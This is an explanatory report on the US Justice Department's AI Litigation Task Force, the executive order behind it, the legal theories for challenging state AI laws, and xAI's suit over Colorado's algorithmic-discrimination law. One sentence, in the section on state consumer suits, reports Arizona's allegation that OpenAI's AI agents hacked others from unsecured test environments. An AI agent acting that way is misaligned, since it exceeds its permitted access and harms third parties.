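# The US Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force

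## How the task force was created and how it chooses state laws to challenge

The AI Litigation Task Force is a unit of the US Department of Justice whose only assigned job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence in court. President Donald Trump ordered its creation in December 2025, and Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up on 9 January 2026. The department is publicly known to have acted against state AI laws in two cases, both already started by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2026 the department moved to join xAI's suit over a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and it has filed a brief in xAI's suit over Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of real people. In November 2026 the department announced a much broader Super Intelligence Task Force, which is to absorb the older unit.

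Congress has passed no general statute on AI, and states have written their own rules. The usual way to override conflicting state rules is preemption, in which a valid federal statute displaces state laws that conflict with it. Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), dates the effort in Congress to preempt state AI laws to June 2025, when Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to put a moratorium on them into a budget bill. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99–1.

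Later attempts have been more modest. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft that would override state laws that conflict with it. In June two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, states could not make or enforce laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. The draft would leave in place state laws of general application and state laws on how people offer or use AI products. That wording would probably spare a ban on nudification tools, a kind of law the department is contesting in court. Jung reports that the House Commission on AI and the Innovation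 Economy refused to treat the draft as a basis for talks. Attorneys general from both parties, 26 in all, were still urging Congress in late September to set up a comprehensive framework, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

States meanwhile kept legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report from June, found that lawmakers had retreated from sweeping bills, including ones that held developers accountable for bias, after governors vetoed or otherwise blocked them. Lawmakers then proposed narrower measures on chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI and preventing an AI-caused catastrophe. On 1 December the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade association, was still reporting growth in state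 regulation and bipartisan interest in it (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). The shift to narrower laws matters for the task force because Trump's order uses the earlier, broader type as its example.

### The December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Executive orders direct federal agencies, but they cannot repeal state laws or bind state legislatures. The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens with three complaints about state regulation: that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups; that some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders.

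The order singles out only one state law, which it describes as "a new Colorado law banning 'algorithmic discrimination'". It claims the law may force AI models to produce false results to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. This is a prediction about a law not yet in effect, and the order gives no example of such a result.

Section 2 sets a policy of sustaining American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Section 3 gives the Attorney General 30 days to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that do not fit that policy. The listed grounds for a challenge are that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment".

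The task force can therefore target a state law for being inconsistent with the section 2 policy, but that inconsistency does not make the law invalid. Deciding which laws are inconsistent is a political judgement, since almost any regulation burdens someone. To defeat a law, the department must persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with a valid federal rule. The third ground on the list leaves the choice of legal theory open, and LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, reads section 3 as authorising a challenge on any legal basis the department can find.

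Section 3 of the order has no exceptions, so the task force may challenge a child-safety law if the Attorney General considers it unlawful. The exceptions in section 8 apply only to a recommendation to Congress, which two White House advisers must draft, for a federal statute that would preempt conflicting state laws. The recommendation must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data-centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the section allows other topics to be added. A state could not hold the department to these exceptions in any case, because section 9 says the order creates no right that a party can enforce against the United States.

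### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Bondi created the task force one day before the deadline. The Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026) is a short memorandum to all of the department's employees. It mostly quotes the order, but it also sets out the task force's membership. The Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and the Associate Attorney General, who ranks third in the department, is vice chair. The other members come from the staffs of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General (who represents the government in the Supreme Court), and from the Civil Division, which handles much of the department's non-criminal litigation. The Attorney General can add other offices at will.

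The memorandum also repeats the order's instruction to consult four White House officials "from time to time" about state laws that "warrant challenge": the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, the President's assistant for science and technology, the President's assistant for economic policy, and the White House Counsel. Neither document requires anyone to record or publish those consultations, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given case began with the department's lawyers or with the White House.

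Much else about the unit is not public. The memorandum does not state the unit's staff size or budget, or list its cases. The order sets aside no money for the unit and makes all its instructions subject to available appropriations. When S&P Global Market Intelligence contacted the department shortly before the March deadlines, the department referred it to the January memorandum. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, which covered the memorandum when Bondi circulated it, reported that the President's order had opponents in both parties.

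### How the department picks its targets

Section 4 of the order set up a formal source of targets by giving the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation was to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the order's policy, along with laws that Commerce thought it should refer to the task force. The order does not define "onerous", but the evaluation must at least cover laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

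According to Jung's WLF commentary of 22 June, Commerce had still not published the evaluation more than three months after it was due, so no state law yet carried the official label. The delay also pushed back the Federal Communications Commission's deadline to begin considering a national disclosure standard, which was set at 90 days after the evaluation's publication. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not issued the statement due in March on how federal consumer law might preempt state AI laws. Of the agencies with tasks due by 11 March, only the Justice Department had completed its work.

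Whether the task force must wait for the Commerce Department's list of state laws depends on how one reads the order. The law firm Baker Botts, in *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape*, described a sequence in which Commerce first identifies laws and then refers them. That is a natural reading of section 4 alone. Under section 3, however, the task force is to challenge unlawful state AI laws "including, if appropriate," those on the Commerce list, which makes the list one source among several. Bondi's memorandum does not mention the list. The Justice Department moved against Colorado's law in April although no list existed, which supports the looser reading.

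Colorado's law was the obvious first choice because it is the only one the order singles out. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal specifically mentioned the law, even though the state had already repealed it.

The more consequential candidates are laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, identifies three states that have enacted them: California, New York and Illinois. These laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's written plans for managing severe risks) and incident reporting. The order names none of them, and neither of the department's two known cases concerns one. But they fit one of the Commerce criteria rather well, since a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident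 is a duty to disclose. The order does not decide whether such a duty violates the First Amendment, because Commerce only has to list laws that "may" compel disclosure unconstitutionally.

The order can also affect a state that is never sued. Section 5 makes states with listed laws ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for money from the federal broadband programme known as BEAD that is meant for purposes other than building networks. It also directs every agency to assess whether it may make discretionary grants conditional on a state not enacting an AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. A state that already has such a law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasts. These laws expressly include any that the task force has challenged, so a challenge could put grant money at risk well before a judge rules. The threat to funding is also the order's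 main way of influencing pending bills, which the task force cannot ordinarily challenge in court because there is no law yet to enforce. The threat is weaker while the Commerce list is missing, and Levy's reporting suggests that it had not stopped many legislatures by June.

### Three ways of acting in court

After choosing a law to challenge, the department can file its own suit. The United States is then the plaintiff, usually against the state or the official who enforces the law, and chooses the court, the timing and the claims. But it must show that the law injures the United States itself and that it has a legal basis for suing. A company in xAI's position can meet these requirements more easily because it can point to the cost of compliance, the penalties it faces and, where the law touches on speech, its own First Amendment rights, which the federal government does not have. This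 is probably part of why Jung observed that the department "relied on a private plaintiff" in Colorado and would face greater challenges in cases it brings alone.

Intervention means joining a suit someone else has filed. The department asks the court for permission to join and, if the judge agrees, becomes a party with its own claims. It can then file motions, gather evidence and appeal. It can sometimes continue the case after the original plaintiff settles or withdraws, if it has a sufficient stake of its own. The department intervened in this way in Colorado.

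The least demanding way for the department to put the federal government's view before a court is to file a statement of interest, as it did in Minnesota. A federal statute allows the Attorney General to send lawyers to attend to the interests of the United States in any case pending in a federal or state court, and the department relies on it to file briefs in cases between other parties. The United States does not become a party, so it brings no claim and cannot appeal, and the judge decides how much weight the brief's arguments deserve.

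In each kind of case, the early dispute is usually over a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement of a law until the case is decided. A full constitutional case can last years, and without an injunction a company may have to comply in the meantime or risk penalties. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), whoever asks for the order must show that they are likely to win the case, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favours them and that the order serves the public interest. A judge who blocks a law because it is probably invalid can still uphold it at the end of the case. Only a party to the case can ask for the order, though a statement of interest can support the request.

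Both of the department's known actions against state AI laws took the lighter forms. The department also sues states over other matters. On 3 December 2026 its website carried announcements of its second suit against Illinois over in-state tuition for immigrants without legal status and of a permanent injunction against California laws that restricted federal law enforcement operations. It probably relied on xAI in the AI cases more because suing alone was legally difficult, or because xAI was ready to sue first, than because it is generally reluctant to take states to court.

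### A new Attorney General and a larger task force

By 7 May 2026, Todd Blanche had replaced Bondi, who created the task force, as acting Attorney General (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Lead Attorney in Trump's Big Law Fights to Resign*, 2026). The Department of Justice's *Select Publications* page still gives him that title for a letter of 29 June, but by December the department was calling him Attorney General. The January memorandum makes the Attorney General, or a designee, chair of the task force, so the handover required no new document. Blanche has shown no more interest in regulation than Bondi did. In September, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) reported that he opposed new AI laws and pointed to existing ones.

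The bigger change came on 5 November, when the department announced the Super Intelligence Task Force. The name follows a September order in which Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official documents. J News Network's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), which relays the department's release, lists its targets as foreign states and the groups they sponsor, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud or other unlawful conduct. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and act as its main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

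The new body's purpose is separate from suing states, but *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the trade publication Nextgov, reports that it will absorb the AI Litigation Task Force under an internal memorandum from Blanche dated 13 October. J News Network's account of the public release does not mention state laws, so for now the evidence for the merger comes from press reports of the memorandum. Some continuity in leadership is likely, because Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, whose office Bondi gave the vice chair of the old unit, leads the new body with Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss. It is less clear what happens to the "sole responsibility" that Trump's order prescribed, now that the lawyers who challenge state laws belong to a group whose main business is prosecution. The department has not disclosed the staff or cost of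 either unit.

The new body has also begun advising companies on their conduct. On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Weiss urged companies to limit their AI agents' authority, monitor the agents' effects in real time and "welcome independent testing". In November Weiss had also spoken of firmer regular reporting on AI risks. The California, New York and Illinois laws deal with similar matters. A federal prosecutor's advice does not bind companies as a state law does, and the constitutional objections to the state laws would remain. Still, lawyers from the same task force would find it harder to argue in court that risk reporting is a pointless burden on the industry.

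### State suits under general consumer law

States can act against an AI company without an AI statute. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits against OpenAI, each in its own state's courts. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that the suits all allege OpenAI broke state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing safety testing. Arizona also alleges that the company hid design features that foster dependence, offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical and legal advice, and failed to secure the test environments from which its AI agents hacked others. Arkansas and Montana also rely on state privacy laws. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

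These cases do not fit easily within the task force's mandate. Trump's order is directed at "State AI laws", a term it never defines, and a consumer protection act that applies equally to used cars and diet pills is hard to describe as one. Yet the suits could restrict an AI developer more than many AI statutes do. The states are asking for civil penalties, the deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts particular safeguards. The department could file a statement of interest, which federal law also allows in state courts, and argue that an order stopping AI development in one state would in practice apply nationwide. It would be arguing mostly against Republicans, who hold the attorney general's office in all of the eight states except Arizona. It would also have to explain the actions of the FTC, which on the day of the filings reportedly sent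 OpenAI and Anthropic its own demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing.

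## The legal grounds for challenging a state AI law

Trump's order lists three grounds for challenging a state AI law: interstate commerce, existing federal regulations, and any other reason the law is unlawful. In court, these become ordinary constitutional claims, which judges decide using tests they developed in earlier cases about melons, pork and prescription drugs.

### Interstate commerce

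The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read this power as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant commerce clause. It bars a state from favouring its own businesses over those of other states and from burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. It also restricts a state from controlling business that takes place elsewhere, though the extent of that restriction is disputed.

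A state most clearly violates the dormant Commerce Clause when it discriminates against other states' businesses. If a state exempted local developers from its AI safety rules, a court would almost certainly strike down the exemption unless the state could prove it had no neutral way to serve a legitimate purpose. Few AI laws discriminate this way, since they usually apply to anyone who offers a product in the state. A law with a high size threshold may in practice cover only companies based elsewhere, but the Supreme Court held in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) that this alone is not discrimination.

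A neutral law still has to pass the balancing test of *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law with a legitimate purpose stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits. In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona so that the boxes would carry the state's name. The Court ruled for the grower, which already had a packing shed just across the border in California and would have had to build a new plant for about $200,000 to comply.

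The administration's best argument under *Pike* is that the costs of complying with many state laws add up. One state's reporting form is cheap to complete, but fifty forms with different deadlines and definitions might cost a start-up more than the safety benefit is worth. States can answer that a court has to weigh the law in front of it, and that a company's compliance costs are not the same as a burden on trade between states. The administration's argument would be much stronger if the department could identify two states whose requirements a single model cannot meet at the same time.

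The rule against regulating conduct in other states looked more promising for challengers before *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). That case concerned a California law that bans the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. California imports nearly all its pork, so the cost fell mostly on farms in other states. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate, but argued that states can almost never pass laws whose practical effect is to control business outside their borders. All nine justices rejected that argument. The producers also lost their *Pike* claim 5–4, although six justices made clear that courts should keep using the balancing test.

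*Ross* left in force some older decisions against laws that tied local prices to prices in other states. In June 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit relied on those decisions to keep a Minnesota law on hold. The law penalised manufacturers for "excessive" price increases on generic drugs sold to consumers in the state. Judge Kobes (2025), in *Ass'n for Accessible Medicines v. Keith Ellison, Atty. General*, cited Minnesota's concession that a Colorado manufacturer would face a penalty for selling to a New Jersey distributor above the permitted price if the drugs later ended up in Minnesota. The court concluded that Minnesota was probably controlling the price of sales made wholly outside the state. It also rejected Minnesota's argument that *Ross* had created a presumption in favour of laws that do not discriminate.

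The decision's reach is uncertain. Minnesota's *Petition for Rehearing or Rehearing En Banc* (2025) argued that it conflicted with *Ross* and with rulings from the Third and Ninth Circuits, but the court denied the petition in a two-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Denies Rehearing of Minnesota Drug Price Law Pause* (2025). Other courts have split over similar laws. The Congressional Research Service's *State Actions to Lower Drug Prices* notes that the Fourth Circuit held Maryland's law unconstitutional in 2018, while a federal trial judge declined to block Illinois's in 2025. A scheduling order in the Seventh Circuit's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026) shows that the parties were still filing briefs in the Illinois appeal in July 2026. Geography matters for the task force because the Eighth Circuit's ruling binds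 federal trial judges in Minnesota but not in Colorado, which is in the Tenth Circuit.

Suppose a developer in Texas trains one model for the whole country, and another state requires every developer offering such a model to its residents to publish a safety plan. The rule treats local and Texan developers alike, so it does not discriminate. Under *Pike*, the burden is the cost of writing and publishing the plan, plus whatever the developer loses by revealing it. The benefit is that residents and regulators learn how the developer handles severe risks. The burden is unlikely to be "clearly excessive" relative to that benefit.

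The department's stronger argument would be that the plan must describe training that takes place in Texas, and that the developer cannot train a separate model for each state. But an Iowa pig farmer could make much the same argument about barns, and the pork producers in *Ross* lost. The developer also remains free to sell the model to Texans on any terms it likes.

The answer could be different if the state instead fined the Texan developer for licensing the model to a company in Oklahoma without an approved safety test, after a customer of that company used the model in the regulating state. The state would then be setting conditions for a deal between two out-of-state companies, as Minnesota did with drugs. It could still reply that the older cases concern prices, not safety tests. Laws that regulate training or licensing outside the state, whether or not the developer does business in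 the state, are therefore the most vulnerable to challenge on this ground. A law that requires developers to publish something as a condition of doing business in the state is much safer.

### Preemption by existing federal rules

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. In express preemption, Congress says in a statute that federal law displaces state law. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives two examples: states may not regulate airlines' prices, routes and services, and they mostly need a federal waiver to set their own emissions limits for new vehicles. Field preemption applies where federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts conclude Congress left no room for the states. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both the federal and state laws, or where the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to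 achieve.

Trump's order does not preempt state laws by itself, because the President needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to make binding law. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills by executive order. BakerHostetler's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* told companies that state AI laws stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. The drafters seem to have understood this limit, since they also asked for a bill.

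The phrase "existing Federal regulations" literally means binding rules that agencies have already made under powers Congress gave them. No such rule governs AI in general, but some govern products that contain it. Federal law restricts the safety requirements that states can add for medical devices, and it bars state vehicle standards that differ from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance. A state law that requires separate tests for the AI in a medical scanner or a car could conflict with those provisions. There is no comparable federal rule that would conflict with a state law requiring safety plans for frontier models.

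The department might argue that the federal government has chosen to leave AI lightly regulated and that states are undoing that choice. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar argument in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). Congress had let federal oil price controls lapse, and oil companies claimed that this barred Puerto Rico from regulating petrol prices. The justices held that preemption requires a statute that is still in force.

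The administration has looked to federal agencies for a rule that would override state AI laws. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on state and local limits on AI. According to PYMNTS, industry groups urged it to use section 253 of the Communications Act, which overrides state rules that prohibit companies from providing telecommunications services. In December, Trump's order told the FCC to consider a disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. Later that month, attorneys general from 23 jurisdictions replied to the industry groups that their own AI laws were not "remotely related" to the entry or operation of telecommunications networks, as Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down* reports. The objection is serious, since a law on automated hiring does not stop a company from providing phone service.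 FCC chairman Brendan Carr promised to open the proceeding that the order asked for while staying "open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop.

The FTC, the consumer protection and competition agency, issued the July 2026 proposal that named Colorado's law. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement based on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, and the comment period closed on 31 July. At the end of August the official record still listed the statement as a proposal without an effective date.

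Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to answer accurately and serve the user's purpose. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other goal may therefore be deceiving its customers, and obeying a state law is no excuse. A state law that requires the deception conflicts with section 5 of the FTC Act. The FTC's main examples are Colorado's original AI law and the narrower one that replaced it. It worries that developers who could be liable for a customer's discriminatory use will alter their models' output to protect themselves.

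This theory has an obvious gap, because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by telling users clearly and persistently what its model aims to do. A company that adjusts its model to comply with state law and discloses this can therefore obey both governments, so there is no direct conflict. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could instead argue obstacle preemption, on the ground that state liability pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That is probably the best version of the federal case, but a court would have to find that one purpose of a general ban on deception is to protect AI output from state law.

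States also dispute the FTC's power to preempt their AI laws. In a comment on behalf of 21 attorneys general, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) relied on *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The comment contrasts the FTC Act with the federal cigarette labelling statute, which expressly bars state rules on the same subject.

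Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which oppose the proposal, add in a joint comment (2026) that a policy statement creates no legal duties. They cite the FCC's attempt to enforce a 2005 policy statement on internet access against Comcast, which a federal appeals court threw out in 2010. They also note that the only case the FTC cites on preemption, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), concerned gas pipelines, over which Congress had given a federal agency detailed control. Section 5 does not give the FTC that kind of control over AI.

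The proposal is unlikely to help the task force much in court, even if the FTC adopts it. Judges may consider its reasoning but need not defer to it. The FTC could test the theory by suing a company for deception and waiting for the company to cite a state law in its defence. Laws that require changes to a model's answers would be the most vulnerable to this argument, while laws that make companies tell users more are hard to describe as requiring deception.

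### Free speech and equal protection

The order's last category is open-ended. The most likely claims under it are that a state law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech or the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.

The outcome of a speech challenge depends heavily on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification the court demands. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The state usually fails. Content-neutral rules face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the rule and that interest. Courts can review compelled disclosures more leniently. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual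 and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

Challenges to frontier AI laws will often depend on whether *Zauderer* applies. A report that a model's weights were stolen is factual, but a safety plan also contains judgements about which dangers are serious, so the department could argue that the state is forcing a company to speak on a contested subject. It could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The states' best reply is that a safety plan describes what a company does with its own product, and that the law leaves the company free to choose its views on risk. On that reasoning, incident-reporting requirements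 seem fairly safe, while a duty to publish opinions on bias or misinformation seems much harder to defend.

When a state limits what a model may produce, a court first has to decide whether the output is anyone's protected speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argue in a comment to the FTC that it is. They rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which protected video games even though the player's choices shape what appears on the screen, and on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which treated a social media platform's selection of posts as expression. They also argue that users have their own right to receive the output. But the majority in *Moody* expressly declined to address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, and Justice Barrett asked in a concurrence whether choices a platform hands over to AI are still its own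 expression.

States are more likely to win First Amendment challenges when they can describe a law as regulating conduct. A hiring tool's score for an applicant is a step in an employment decision, and a state can forbid hiring discrimination even when an employer discriminates through words. Some speech, such as fraud and child sexual abuse material, has no First Amendment protection. *Moody* also made it harder to strike down a whole law before anyone has enforced it, because the challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Laws that limit otherwise lawful output are most at risk. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), for example, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election material.

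The free-speech argument is somewhat awkward for the administration, because if a model's answers are protected speech when Colorado regulates them, they are presumably also protected when the FTC does. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even supporters of preemption had free-speech doubts about the proposal. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

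Equal protection claims depend on the level of scrutiny a court applies. A state law that sorts people by race faces strict scrutiny, one that sorts them by sex needs an "exceedingly persuasive" justification, and most others need only a rational basis. A neutral law does not face the stricter tests merely because it affects groups differently. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the challenger must show that the state intended to discriminate.

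The department has argued in Colorado that a state forces private companies to discriminate when it makes them liable for disparate impact, a worse outcome for a protected group that results from a neutral rule. A developer afraid of liability may adjust its model until the groups' results match, and the simplest way to do that is to treat individuals differently by race or sex. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which ended most race-conscious university admissions, makes courts more receptive to this argument.

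States can reply that a ban on unjustified disparities does not classify anybody. A company can often comply without looking at an individual's race, for example by dropping postcode as a hiring criterion if it predicts race but not job performance. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the federal housing statute in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), although it warned against remedies that amount to quotas. A state law is more vulnerable to challenge if it exempts programmes that favour particular groups, because the law itself then distinguishes between groups.

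### When the United States can sue

Even with a good argument against a state law, the United States needs both an injury to itself and a statute or traditional judicial remedy that lets it sue. States cannot claim sovereign immunity against the federal government, so it can name the state itself as a defendant, which a company usually cannot do.

Preemption is the easiest ground for the United States to sue on by itself, because it has an interest in the supremacy of its own laws. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), it sued over a state immigration law and won on most of the provisions in dispute. In AI cases, it is hard to find a federal rule that the state has violated.

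In a challenge based on interstate commerce, the department can cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the government seek an order against a railway strike that was blocking trains and mail. A state would answer that a reporting requirement does not block commerce and that affected companies can sue for themselves. The outcome is hard to predict because businesses have brought most of the modern dormant commerce clause cases.

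First Amendment claims are the least suited to a federal suit because the rights belong to developers and users. Equal protection rights also belong to people rather than the government. Congress has authorised the Attorney General to sue over particular subjects, such as segregated schools, but courts have resisted recognising a general power to sue over violations of people's rights. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), the Third Circuit dismissed a federal suit over police abuse because no statute authorised the government to sue on behalf of the residents whose rights were at stake.

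Much of this difficulty goes away once a company has sued. The company has the required injury, and under *Town of Chester v. Laroe Estates* (2017) a party that joins a case needs its own standing only if it seeks relief that the original plaintiff has not sought. For equal protection claims, Section 902 of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also lets the Attorney General intervene in a federal case that alleges unequal treatment by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, after certifying that the case is "of general public importance". The United States can then obtain the same relief as if it had brought the case itself. Section 902 does not cover speech or commerce claims, so for those the department would have to meet the ordinary rules for intervention or leave the argument to the company.

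## Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. No court has ruled on whether it was constitutional. Within five weeks of xAI's suit, the state had agreed not to enforce the law and had enacted a narrower replacement.

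### What the 2024 law required

SB24-205 applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one. The law covered decisions about education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. It defined "substantial factor" broadly, including any AI-generated content about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision.

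The law's central requirement was that developers of these systems, and the businesses that used them ("deployers"), take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Without the word "unlawful", the definition would have covered any statistical gap between groups.

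Developers also had to give deployers documents on the system's discrimination risks, its training data and the steps taken to reduce bias. They had to publish a summary of how they managed those risks, and tell the state attorney general within 90 days if they learned that a system had probably caused algorithmic discrimination. Deployers needed a risk-management policy. They also had to assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it, according to a summary on the New Mexico Legislature's website.

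Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. If a company met the law's specific requirements, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise, as Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

Under the most contested provision, a system did not cause algorithmic discrimination if a company offered or used it solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

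### xAI's suit

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in the federal trial court in Denver on 9 April 2026. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) contains six claims, two of them about free speech.

xAI argues that designing an AI model is a form of expression, and that it built its model, Grok, to be "maximally truth-seeking". Every way of reducing discriminatory results, such as rebalancing the training data or changing the model's standing instructions, would alter Grok's answers. xAI calls the duty of care content-based because it applies when Grok assesses job applicants but not when it writes code. It also sees the diversity exemption as proof that the state favours one viewpoint.

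This argument probably overstates the law's effect on Grok. The developer's duty covered only risks from a system's "intended and contracted uses", and xAI's consumer terms prohibit using Grok for high-stakes decisions about people. The terms for xAI's business products do not expressly prohibit this, so the law would have mattered mainly for those products.

The claim against the disclosure requirements is stronger. xAI rejects Colorado's definition of discrimination but would have to apply it when describing how the company reduces algorithmic discrimination. xAI cites research cataloguing dozens of competing measures of fairness to argue that the required statements are neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. Colorado could answer that a company can describe its own testing without endorsing the state's views.

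xAI argues that the law regulates conduct outside Colorado, and gives the example of a Colorado resident who visits a clinic in another state. If the clinic used Grok for a medical decision, xAI could be liable in Colorado even though the company, the clinic and the decision were all elsewhere. The example is a good one, but the Supreme Court's pork decision left the most room for challenges to laws that directly regulate out-of-state deals by people with no connection to the state. xAI, however, has many registered users in Colorado and sells to businesses there. xAI separately claims that the law burdens interstate commerce, relying largely on the cost of changing Grok nationwide and the lack of any legislative findings that AI systems discriminate.

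xAI also calls the law too vague to follow. It asks how far back "historical discrimination" goes, and whether it includes the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the nineteenth century. That is a fair question about the exemption. The complaint about "reasonable care" is weaker, since courts have applied that standard in negligence cases for generations.

The last claim is that the law denies equal protection because the state requires developers to guard against some unequal treatment but permits other unequal treatment that serves diversity. This is the claim the Justice Department took up.

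### The Justice Department's complaint

On 24 April the department filed a motion to intervene and attached its own complaint. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that Colorado did not oppose the motion and that Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day.

The department's case is about equal protection, not compelled speech. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) objects that the law requires companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact and that it exempts some discrimination meant to advance diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, lawyers at Jenner & Block, describe the same two grounds. Where the complaint alleges that the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI", the alleged coercion is to treat people differently by race or sex, not to express an opinion.

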